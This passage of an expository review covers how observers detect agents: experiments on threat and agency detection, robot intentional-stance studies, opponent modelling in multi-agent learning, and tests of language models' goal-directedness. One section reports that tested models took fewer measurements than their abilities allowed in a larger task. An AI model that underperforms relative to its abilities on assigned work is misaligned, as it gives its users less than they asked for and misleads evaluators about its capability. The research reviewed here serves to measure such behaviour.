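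Watching someone act while the harm from each kind of mistake stays fixed can't separate these explanations. Suppose one observer has accurate beliefs and acts when the probability of an agent reaches 2%, while another multiplies the odds of an agent by 50 and acts at 50%. They will treat the same objects as agents. To tell them apart, someone has to change how harmful the mistakes are. If a false alarm and a missed agent become equally harmful, the accurate observer's threshold rises to 50%, while the biased observer acts as before.

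An observer who had the bias and also weighed the costs would correct for the costs twice, and would act whenever the true odds of an agent were better than 1 to 2,500. With one agent per thousand objects, they would treat an object as an agent even if its behaviour was twice as likely to come from a device as from an agent. A bias in belief would therefore mainly help creatures that can't weigh costs when they act.

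Efferson and colleagues varied the costs in an experiment with 670 people in Zurich. A die roll set a hidden state to red with probability 1/3 and to blue otherwise. Before guessing the state, each person got a private hint that was right 60% of the time. When either mistake cost 6 francs, the threshold for guessing red was 50%. A red hint raised the probability of red to only 43%, so someone with no other information should always have guessed blue. In other sessions, guessing blue when the state was red cost 12 francs. This lowered the threshold to 6/18, or 33%, and made a red hint enough to justify guessing red. The share of red guesses rose from 16.9% to 58.8%.

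In some sessions, Efferson and colleagues also described the red state as if an agent were behind it. Participants read "we will reward you" or "we will punish you" instead of reading that their income would rise or fall. This had no detectable effect on their guesses, which is weak evidence against Barrett's hypothesis because wording may not activate a detector that evolved for predators. The effect of the costs is much better evidence, and it shows that people will make many more false alarms without any distortion in their beliefs.

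### Frightening people to see whether they detect more agents

If the detector evolved to protect people from danger, we might expect people to report more non-existent agents when they feel threatened. *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device* (Maij, van Schie and van Elk, 2019) tested this in six experiments with 233 people. In four of them, participants watched moving dots for two seconds and said whether they had seen a person walking. Half the displays contained a walker, made of 12 dots at the joints of the body, among 48 to 192 distracting dots. The other half contained the same 12 dots in scrambled positions.

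| Source of threat | What participants had to detect | People tested | Anxiety with and without the threat (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures such as snakes and guns, compared with exciting ones | Walker | 30 | Not measured |
| The same pictures, compared with unpleasant ones | Walker | 33 | 1.87 and 2.00 |
| Horror music, with everyone hearing both kinds | Walker | 31 | 2.55 and 1.87 |
| Horror music, with separate groups | Walker | 63 | Not reported |
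| Horror music | Intention in moving shapes | 45 | 1.49 and 1.13 |
| Dark basement in virtual reality | Voice in white noise | 31 | 2.82 and 1.80 |

Maij and colleagues had to separate how well people could detect an agent from how ready they were to report one. They used two standard measures:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of displays with an agent in which the person reported one, and *z* converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A higher *d′* means the person distinguishes the two kinds of display better. A positive *c* means they lean towards answering "no agent", and a negative *c* means they lean towards "agent". In the usual model of such tasks, *c* is ln(k)/d′, where *k* is the Bayes factor the person requires before reporting an agent. When agents are present half the time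 and both mistakes are equally bad, *k* should be 1, which makes *c* 0.

Threat didn't significantly change *c* in any of the six experiments. In the five that used walkers or voices, *c* was positive, so people were too reluctant to report an agent. Across all the experiments, people reported an agent in 26.1% of the trials without one, but they missed real agents even more often. Maij and colleagues conclude that "hypersensitive" is the wrong word.

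The moving shapes were the exception. People leaned slightly towards seeing intention, although only a third of the clips were designed to show it. They saw it in 55% of the clips with random movement, but in only 10% of those where shapes bounced off each other and the walls. We would expect this if people compare explanations, because mechanics explains bouncing well but not random turns.

These experiments are a limited test of Barrett's idea. The threats were mild, and the second set of pictures didn't make participants more anxious. The threat also had nothing to do with the agents, since horror music doesn't make it worse to miss a walker made of dots. Someone who weighed the consequences of each error would have no reason to change their answers. Even if threat had lowered *c*, this could have meant either that people thought agents were more likely or that they required less evidence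 to report one.

Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen (2024), in *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection*, made the agents themselves threatening. Participants spent five minutes in an empty, foggy virtual forest and pressed a button whenever they detected one of the "beings" that supposedly lived there. Among the 199 people in the analysis, those who expected hostile beings pressed the button 4.89 times on average, compared with 3.08 times for those who expected neutral ones. If hostility made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off. A further test couldn't rule out an effect large enough to matter, so the question remains open. More anxious people also reported more beings, but they rated their anxiety after the walk, so the detections may have caused the anxiety.

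### Strong expectations instead of a special detector

Marc Andersen, who studies religion, proposed a different explanation in 2019, based on *predictive processing*, the theory that the brain predicts its sensory input and combines those predictions with the evidence roughly according to Bayes' rule. In fog or darkness, the senses provide little evidence, so the Bayes factor is close to 1 and the posterior stays close to the prior. Someone who expects ghosts in a forest may then perceive one without having any special detector. In this account, danger makes no difference unless it also makes an agent seem more likely.

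In *I see moving people*, Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026) tested this on 74 people with the same kind of walker. They told one group that 75% of the displays contained a walker and the other that 25% did, although the true figure was 50%. If both mistakes are equally bad, people who believe the 75% figure should require a Bayes factor of 1/3 before answering "yes", and those who believe the 25% figure should require 3. Their values of *c* should differ by 2 × ln(3)/*d′*, or about 2.2/*d′*. This gap should grow as added dots make the walker harder to see and lower *d′*.

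The group that expected more walkers answered "yes" more readily, and the gap was largest, at 0.53, in the displays with the most distracting dots. Even that gap is much smaller than the rule's prediction of 2.2/*d′*, which would be 1.1 even if *d′* were as high as 2. Some participants may have doubted what they were told. The 26 who had guessed the study's purpose by the halfway point showed no clear effect of expectations.

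Adding dots also made people more likely to answer "no", whatever they expected. Szymanek and colleagues count this against the idea of a detector that fires whenever the evidence is ambiguous. But the result doesn't fit the simplest predictive-processing account either. On that account, people who expect a walker in three displays out of four should answer "yes" more readily as the evidence gets worse. The participants may have taken their failure to find a walker as a sign that there was none, without allowing for how hard the search had become.

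Expectations may have changed people's answers rather than their perception. Szymanek and colleagues acknowledge that people who couldn't see clearly may have used the stated percentage to guess. Someone who had heard that walkers were common could reasonably say "yes" without seeing one.

A general readiness to say "yes" can also look like a bias towards agents. *Perceptual Biases in Relation to Paranormal and Conspiracy Beliefs* avoids this problem by asking visitors to a paranormal fair to classify ambiguous pictures as faces or houses. Believers in the paranormal showed no bias towards faces, while sceptics more often mistook a face for a house. Together, these experiments show that people sometimes detect agents that aren't there. They don't show that people do so more often than is justified by their expectations and the consequences of false alarms and missed agents.

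### Whether people take the intentional stance towards robots

Researchers can use robots to study how people describe something they know is a machine. *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* (Datteri, 2026) reviews the methods. The most developed is the InStance questionnaire (Marchesi et al., 2019), which has 34 scenarios, each with three photographs of the humanoid robot iCub. In one, iCub leans towards its opponent's cards while the opponent looks away. Participants move a slider between "iCub was trying to cheat by looking at his opponent's cards" and "iCub was unbalanced for a moment". The average slider position, from 0 to 100, measures how far they take the intentional stance.

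Other researchers have asked whether a robot seems to have a mind, or changed what participants believed about it and looked for effects on behaviour. They found that a robot's appearance and movements both matter. For example, people preferred an intentional description of a motorised wheelchair more strongly when it reacted to events than when it repeated a fixed cycle. Model comparison predicts this, because a fixed cycle has a very short mechanical description. In another study, a robot's gaze directed people's attention more strongly if they believed a human was controlling the robot. In a brain-scanning study of rock, paper, scissors, some regions associated with thinking about other minds responded to a human opponent but not to a robot that participants believed was intelligent.

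Datteri objects that these methods measure only half of the intentional stance, because the questionnaires cover beliefs and desires but not the assumption that the system will act rationally on them. People can attribute either without the other. Someone who thinks a robot vacuum cleaner wants to recharge, and that it believes its docking station is in the kitchen, may expect it to do whatever best serves that desire. But they may instead expect it to act irrationally, or to follow a fixed rule such as "when it wants to recharge, it turns towards the room with the docking station". Conversely, an engineer can predict that a machine will do what is best for its purpose without attributing any beliefs to it.

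The criticism is sound, and it matters for model selection because you can't predict behavior from a goal and beliefs without a planner. A high InStance score therefore doesn't show what someone expects the robot to do next, or even that they have a full agent model. Datteri also doubts that the two ends of the slider are as different as they look. One supposedly mechanical description is that iCub "tracked the girl's hand movements", which arguably implies that the robot represents those movements internally.

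As a remedy, Datteri suggests adapting the experiment in which infants watched a circle jump over a barrier. A researcher could show people the vacuum cleaner taking a detour around a box on its way to the kitchen, then remove the box and ask which way it will go. Those who assume it is rational should expect the direct route, while those who think it follows a fixed path should expect the detour again.

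Asking people for a prediction would be important, because their actions also depend on how bad each possible mistake would be. Datteri gives the example of a pedestrian deciding whether an approaching driverless car will stop. If being hit is 10,000 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the pedestrian should wait unless the chance that the car won't stop is below about 0.01%. So someone who is 99.9% sure that the car will act rationally on a desire not to hurt anyone should still stay on the kerb.

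## Detecting and modelling agents with machine learning

Just as a pedestrian has to predict cars, a driverless car has to predict people and other cars that are also predicting it. Researchers study this kind of problem with programs that learn by trial and error in a shared simulated world. Each program can treat the others as part of its surroundings or model them as agents with their own goals.

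### Treating other learners as surroundings

In *independent learning*, a program shifts its policy towards actions that have earned it more reward, without separately modelling the other programs. Most such methods assume that the environment follows fixed rules. If the other programs are learning too, an action that used to work can stop working because another program now responds to it differently.

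In practice this often matters less than expected. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, found that independent learners, with little tuning, matched or beat leading methods for training a whole team jointly. Teammates in that game share one goal, so working out a teammate's goal would have added little.

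*Opponent modelling* adds predictions of what the others will do. Many opponent models don't include a goal, so they are device models. In *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), two simulated cars meet and each can go or yield. One learner has no model of the other car, a second predicts the other car from how often it went or yielded in its last 1,000 choices, and a third assumes that the other car will do whatever is worst for the learner. The second learner, which uses a simple device model, most often reached the outcome where one car goes and the other yields. The third learner in effect uses an agent model with the wrong goal, because a driver who wants to get through a junction isn't trying to cause a crash.

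*Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (2025) shows why a device model can be enough. If a planner knows the rule each opponent follows, it can include those rules in its model of how the world changes, and the problem becomes an ordinary single-agent one. If it knows only that each opponent follows one of several rules, it can treat the rule in use as a hidden fact to infer. Attributing a goal to an opponent becomes useful when there are too many possible rules to list.

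### When a model of the opponent's goal pays

In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2026) had two agents compete for food on an 11 × 11 grid, in fog that hides everything beyond a certain distance. Their basic learner is a neural network that estimates the future reward of each move. A second version also receives a map, produced by another network, of where the opponent is probably heading. Petran and Edelkamp trained that other network on recorded games, labelling each moment with the food the opponent went on to reach.

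When training succeeded, the learner with the goal model earned 95% to 99.9% of what two equal players would each get. The basic learner earned 77% to 88% on a map with scattered food and 52% to 107% on a map with the food close together. Some of the basic learner's training runs failed badly, which never happened with the goal model.

The advantage carried over to a new opponent that was also looking for food. It disappeared against an opponent that could see everything, because that opponent chased the learner itself. It also disappeared when food was so plentiful that both versions did well.

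Petran and Edelkamp then blanked out the map of predicted destinations after training. On the map with plenty of food, the learner kept its advantage, so the goal model had mainly helped it to learn. On the scattered map, the learner relied on the predictions during play, though less as the fog thinned. Higher reward alone therefore doesn't show that an agent model's predictions are useful during play. The goal model also needed training beforehand, because when both networks started from scratch together, the early predictions were noise and the learner came to ignore them permanently.

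A learner can also develop a model of its partner without having one built in. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained a network with a memory to play Overcooked, a cooperative kitchen game. Its partners differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve soup, and the network could assign each partner a job. Mon-Williams and colleagues then used *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict one fact from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a partner's speed from the network's memory, and they became more accurate as the game went on. They were much less accurate when the network had no control over who did what.

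This fits the idea that a model of others appears when its benefits outweigh its added complexity. But the network had learned its partner's speed, which is a fact about ability, and it would presumably have stored the speeds of two ovens in the same way.

General ability doesn't guarantee good opponent modelling. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) has language models play as hider or seeker against an opponent that models how another agent learns. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored lower than the 3-billion-parameter version both as seeker (−13.0 versus −4.9) and as hider (−16.1 versus −11.1). Asking models for more reasoning effort didn't consistently improve their scores.

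### Opponents who are modelling you

If the opponent is also predicting the learner, its behaviour depends on what it believes about the learner. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, extended POMDPs to cover this. In an *interactive POMDP*, the hidden state has two parts:

interactive state = (state of the world, model of the other agent)

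The planner assigns probabilities to both parts and updates them with Bayes' rule. The model of the other agent can include that agent's beliefs about the planner, which can include beliefs about the planner's beliefs, and so on indefinitely, so researchers stop at a fixed depth. A level-0 planner treats the other agent as noise, and a level-1 planner models the other agent as a level-0 planner.

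The framework allows both kinds of model that Orseau and colleagues compared. *Subintentional* models have no goals. One gives every action the same probability, and another assumes fixed but unknown frequencies. *Intentional* models include beliefs, preferences and rational choice. Bayesian updating in an interactive POMDP could therefore detect whether the other player is an agent, by shifting probability from one kind of model to the other. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's worked example doesn't use this possibility, because its planner starts with the information that the other player is an agent, and with everything about that player except its beliefs.

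In the example, two players face two doors. One door hides a prize worth 10 and the other a tiger that carries a penalty of 100. On each turn, a player can open a door or take a penalty of 1 to listen for a growl, which seems to come from the correct side 85% of the time. If either player opens a door, the tiger's position is likely to reset. One planner treats the other player as noise that opens each door 10% of the time. A second planner works out what the other player has probably heard and how many turns are left.

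With one turn left, the two planners do equally well in expectation. With two turns, the intentional model has an advantage because it lets the planner account for the other player behaving differently on the last turn. With three, the advantage grows because the planner can also follow the other player's changing beliefs. At one point in the three-turn game, the intentional model gives a 96.6% probability that the other player will listen, while the noise model still gives 80%. If the intentional model's probabilities are right, it describes that move in about 0.18 fewer bits on average.

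The comparison is slightly unfair to the noise model because each planner's value is its own forecast of its winnings. The noise model predicts that the other player will open doors more often, so part of the gap may come from an overly low forecast. But the intentional planner also acts differently. When it hears a door creak, it infers that the tiger has probably moved and that the other player will now listen for two turns. Two growls from one side are then enough for it to open the other door.

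The computation all this requires grows quickly, and *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) gives three reasons: the planner has to consider a huge space of beliefs, the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and nested beliefs make both problems worse. Even a single player with three actions and two possible growls has 27 plans for two turns, 2,187 for three and more than 14 million for four. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) reduces the first problem by tracking a random sample of beliefs instead of all of them, but this doesn't reduce the number of plans.

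Difficulties like these are the basis for Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about two mice that respond to each other. But an observer who only wants to detect an agent needs an agent model that predicts better than the device model, rather than the exact solution, and a level-1 model may be enough.

### Predictors that include themselves

Bayes' rule leads a predictor to the truth only if the predictor gave the truth some weight at the start, a condition known as a *grain of truth*. This condition can be hard to meet when two Bayesian predictors model each other. Suppose Ann has a list of policies that Bob might follow, and Bob has a list for Ann. If Ann adds a policy to her list, her own best policy may change to one that isn't on Bob's list. If Bob then adds that policy, his best policy may change to one that isn't on Ann's list.

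*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) proves that there is a predictor whose list contains agents that use that predictor themselves. Earlier work had solved the problem for agents that treat themselves as separate from the world. The new predictor models a whole universe with itself inside, so it predicts its own actions as well as everyone else's.

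The agent's own policy then becomes evidence about other agents. Suppose the policy takes 1,000 bits to describe. If the universe also contains an unrelated policy of the same length, describing both takes 2,000 bits, but if the second policy is a near copy, describing both might take only 1,020. A prior that favours short descriptions therefore strongly favours the near copy before any agent has acted. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a prior always creates some shared information between an agent's policy and its surroundings. This supports the earlier suggestion that people can describe other agents briefly because they have a planner themselves. The prior doesn't favour agents over simple devices, though, because a rule like a thermostat's may add no more bits than the near copy does.

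Similarity can also change which action is best. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Defecting gives a player more points whatever the other player does. But if a player thinks the other will make the same choice with probability *q*, and treats its own choice as evidence about the other's, it expects 3*q* from cooperating and 5 − 4*q* from defecting. Cooperating is better if *q* is above 5/7. Meulemans and colleagues' predictors choose actions this way, which allows near copies to cooperate. No computer can run these predictors in full, because their prior covers every computable universe.

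In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary networks to play 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. Half the games were against another learner, and half were against a fixed table of five probabilities, one for the first move and one for each combination of moves in the previous round. The learner was not told which kind of opponent it had.

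The learners ended up cooperating with each other, but ended up defecting when Weis and colleagues told them who they were playing or removed the tables from training. Weis and colleagues tested an explanation for this in steps. Playing many different tables teaches a network to work out its opponent's strategy and adapt during the game. A network that adapts is open to extortion, because its opponent can reward it for cooperating while sometimes taking advantage of it. When two extortionate networks play each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation.

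The fixed tables are devices by construction, while the other learners adapt to the results of their actions. It could therefore help a learner in this experiment to distinguish between the two kinds of opponent. Weis and colleagues didn't test whether the networks represent this difference, and the networks might need only a running estimate of how the opponent responds.

### Observers that learn from watching

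Other programs learn to interpret agents without acting themselves. The usual starting point is *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), by Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues. Their network, ToMnet, observed simulated agents in small grids with coloured objects, then predicted their next moves and which objects they would collect. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that ToMnet keeps two summaries of each agent, one for its long-term character and one for its current state of mind. ToMnet also learned to allow for false beliefs. If an object moved while an agent couldn't see it, the network predicted that the agent would go to the old location.

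Some of the agents that ToMnet learned to predict had no goals and chose their moves at random with fixed probabilities. ToMnet can therefore learn device-like behaviour as well as the pursuit of goals. But it only outputs predictions about behaviour, not about whether an agent is present.

Two benchmarks from 2021 adapt the method of measuring what surprises infants. AGENT, by Tianmin Shu and colleagues, uses animated 3D scenes. After some introductory clips, the program sees an expected ending and a surprising one, and it passes if it gives the surprising one a higher surprise score. Guessing would be right half the time. The scenes test four expectations:

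- An agent will keep preferring the same object when the objects change places.
- It will take an efficient route, so it won't jump if there is nothing to jump over.
- If it takes a detour around something hidden from view, there is probably an obstacle there.
- If it has accepted a higher cost to reach one object than another, it probably prefers the first.

The Baby Intuitions Benchmark, by Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues, uses simple shapes seen from above. It tests whether a program treats preferences as specific to each agent and recognizes that an agent may do one thing to make another possible.

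A Bayesian model with built-in planning and physics did well on AGENT, while a network based on ToMnet had trouble generalising to new kinds of scene. The deep-learning models that Gandhi and colleagues tested did not show the expectations infants have. In 2022, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reported near-perfect accuracy on most of the Baby Intuitions tasks with a Bayesian model that infers an agent's preferences and efficiency. Ying and colleagues' comparison of social judgements also supports the Bayesian approach.

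In both benchmarks, the designers have already decided which object is the agent. One Baby Intuitions task comes close to testing detection. A detour should be less surprising from a shape that has already taken needless detours than from one that has always taken the shortest path. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model can handle this by lowering its estimate of the shape's efficiency. If the efficiency is low enough, the goal no longer helps predict the shape's movement, and an observer should consider a device model.

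Opponent models also usually assume that the opponent is an agent. According to *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, one line of work assumes that every agent always follows a goal from a fixed list. Petran and Edelkamp label every opponent with a destination, using its final position if it never reached any food, so even an opponent that wandered at random would get one. The clearest examples of a program determining whether something is an agent are still small, such as Orseau and colleagues' triangle and the classifier that sorted moving dots into humans and objects.

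### Recognising how a network was trained

If the observed system is a neural network, researchers can train networks in different ways and compare the results. Xu and Rivera did this first in small artificial worlds with 10 states and 4 actions, which allow 4¹⁰, or about a million, fixed policies. They generated policies in the two ways their score compares, at random and by optimising for a random reward function. Some reward functions were *sparse*, meaning they rewarded only a few transitions, so doing well required planning further ahead.

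Suppose a particular policy comes up once in 10,000 random reward functions. A uniform draw would produce it about once in a million, so the ratio between the two probabilities, which is its score, is about 105. Such probabilities are hard to calculate in larger worlds, so Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to tell which method had produced a policy. If the classifier saw equal numbers of each kind and gives a probability *q* that the policy came from a reward function, then

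score = *q* / (1 − *q*)

With *q* = 0.9, the score is 9. This is an estimated Bayes factor for optimised policies over random ones.

The most useful clue was whether the policy ever chose an action that left it in the same state. Policies that came from reward functions did so less often and passed through states with more options. But this is only a cue to agency, as self-motion is for infants, because a device with the rule "never stay put" would also avoid such actions.

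Xu and Rivera then fine-tuned versions of the language model Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems. One version learned from every token (a word or part of a word) in each text, while others learned from only one or ten. Xu and Rivera treated learning from few tokens as the counterpart of a sparse reward. They trained a classifier on the models' internal activity, then tested it on models trained on a different set of problems. It rated the one-token models as the most sparsely trained, followed by the ten-token models and then those trained on every token.

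This shows that training leaves traces that carry over between datasets, but it is weak evidence about goals. Learning from one token per text provides much less training signal, so the classifier may be detecting how much fine-tuning changed the model. Xu and Rivera also say they selected the tokens at random, but the function in their code takes the last ones, which usually contain the answer in the first dataset.

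### Comparing performance with ability

MEG, the score by MacDermott and colleagues, often can't distinguish a system that isn't trying from one that isn't able. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, by Tom Everitt and colleagues, tries to separate them by measuring ability first:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

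In one task, a language model was given three to five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements had a typical error of 10%. For an 8 cm block this is 0.8 cm, and averaging 16 measurements reduces it to 0.2 cm. Everitt and colleagues first tested how accurately the model estimated a block's height when that was its only task. They then simulated which towers it would build if it estimated every block that well. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated towers 18 cm and the towers the model actually built 17 cm, the score would be (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or 0.67.

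They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of a full score, and all of them took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, but took only one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score measures something general about them. The score also differs from performance. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a layout it was given, but no better than the others when it also had to plan the layout.

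The method assumes that a model does its best on the small task but may not on the large one. It also measures a model only against the goal in the prompt. A model that learned in training to finish quickly might be pursuing that goal when it skips measurements.

The score has a more basic limit for agent detection, because using it means assuming there is an agent. A short script that measures every block ten times and stacks the two tallest would score 1, since it measures as carefully in the large task as in the small one.

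### Beliefs and plans inside a language model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Raghu Arghal and colleagues, combines evidence from a model's behaviour and its internal representations. The researchers had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids to a goal square, with the whole grid shown as text. It made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model wasn't relying on a habit such as preferring to go right.

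The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. A small neural network identified about 70% of the squares correctly, compared with 39% for a linear probe. Its best estimates of the agent's and the goal's positions were off by less than two squares on average. The researchers treat this reconstructed map as the model's beliefs and ask whether the model's moves make sense given those beliefs.

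| Wall density (0 is open, 1 is a full maze) | Moves that are best on the true map | Moves that are best on the decoded map | Mistakes that are best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

The last column supports the idea that some mistakes come from false beliefs. In the grids with few walls, most of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map were true. The evidence from full mazes is much weaker, because each point in a maze has only one best move, and a map that pointed in a random wrong direction would match about a third of the mistakes.

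Model comparison is less favourable to the decoded map. Averaged over the grid sizes, 87% of the moves were best on the true map and 82.5% were best on the decoded one. An observer predicting the model's next move should therefore assume that the model acts on the true map. The decoded maps did better than the true one when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this gives the observer more ways to fit each move, and the comparison does not penalise the extra flexibility.

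The researchers also found traces of plans in the model's internal activity. A decoder could predict the model's next move from this activity 66% of the time after the model had reasoned in writing, compared with 42% before. It predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases from activity before the reasoning, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To check for this, the researchers replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's choices only when done in every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Changing single layers at the places where the probes had read the map had no effect. The decoded map is therefore only a candidate for the beliefs that guide the model's actions.

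Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose measuring agency by *empowerment*, the amount of information an agent's actions can carry about what it will observe next. They demonstrate it on agents they built, whose beliefs and preferences can be inspected. Empowerment measures control, which a system can have without a goal. For example, three buttons that each turn on a different light give 1.58 bits, even if someone presses them at random.

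### Prompts, personas and tools

Most of these tests measure behaviour that comes from a language model's weights together with a prompt and any tools the surrounding software provides, but report the result as a property of the model alone.

A language model's goal usually comes from its prompt. An observer who counts only the weights as the system can therefore model them as a planner that turns the goal in the prompt into actions. This description is short and applies to every prompt. If the observer counts the prompt as part of the system, they have to attribute a new goal each time the prompt changes.

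A prompt can also change how hard the system seems to try. Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", which improved its towers, though not to the level its abilities allowed. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made the towers worse. The weights were the same each time, so apparent effort is a property of the weights and prompt together.

A persona can have a broader effect, because an instruction to play a bored clerk implies goals, beliefs and a level of effort at once. A low score may then mean that the model is playing the clerk well. To find out which behaviour comes from the weights rather than the persona, an observer can repeat the test with several personas and see which results stay the same.

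Some tendencies persist despite the prompt. When there was no door to open, Arghal and colleagues' grid agent, GPT-OSS-20B, still picked up the useless key in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. Nothing in the prompt made the key worth having, so an observer who looked only at the prompt would have missed this tendency.

Tools change what a system can do, and therefore what counts as full effort. If the developers of the block-stacking task replaced the noisy measurements with exact ones, measuring each block only once would no longer hurt the model's performance. They could instead add a script that repeats every measurement 16 times and returns the average. The model would behave as before, but the system as a whole would look much more determined to build the tallest tower.
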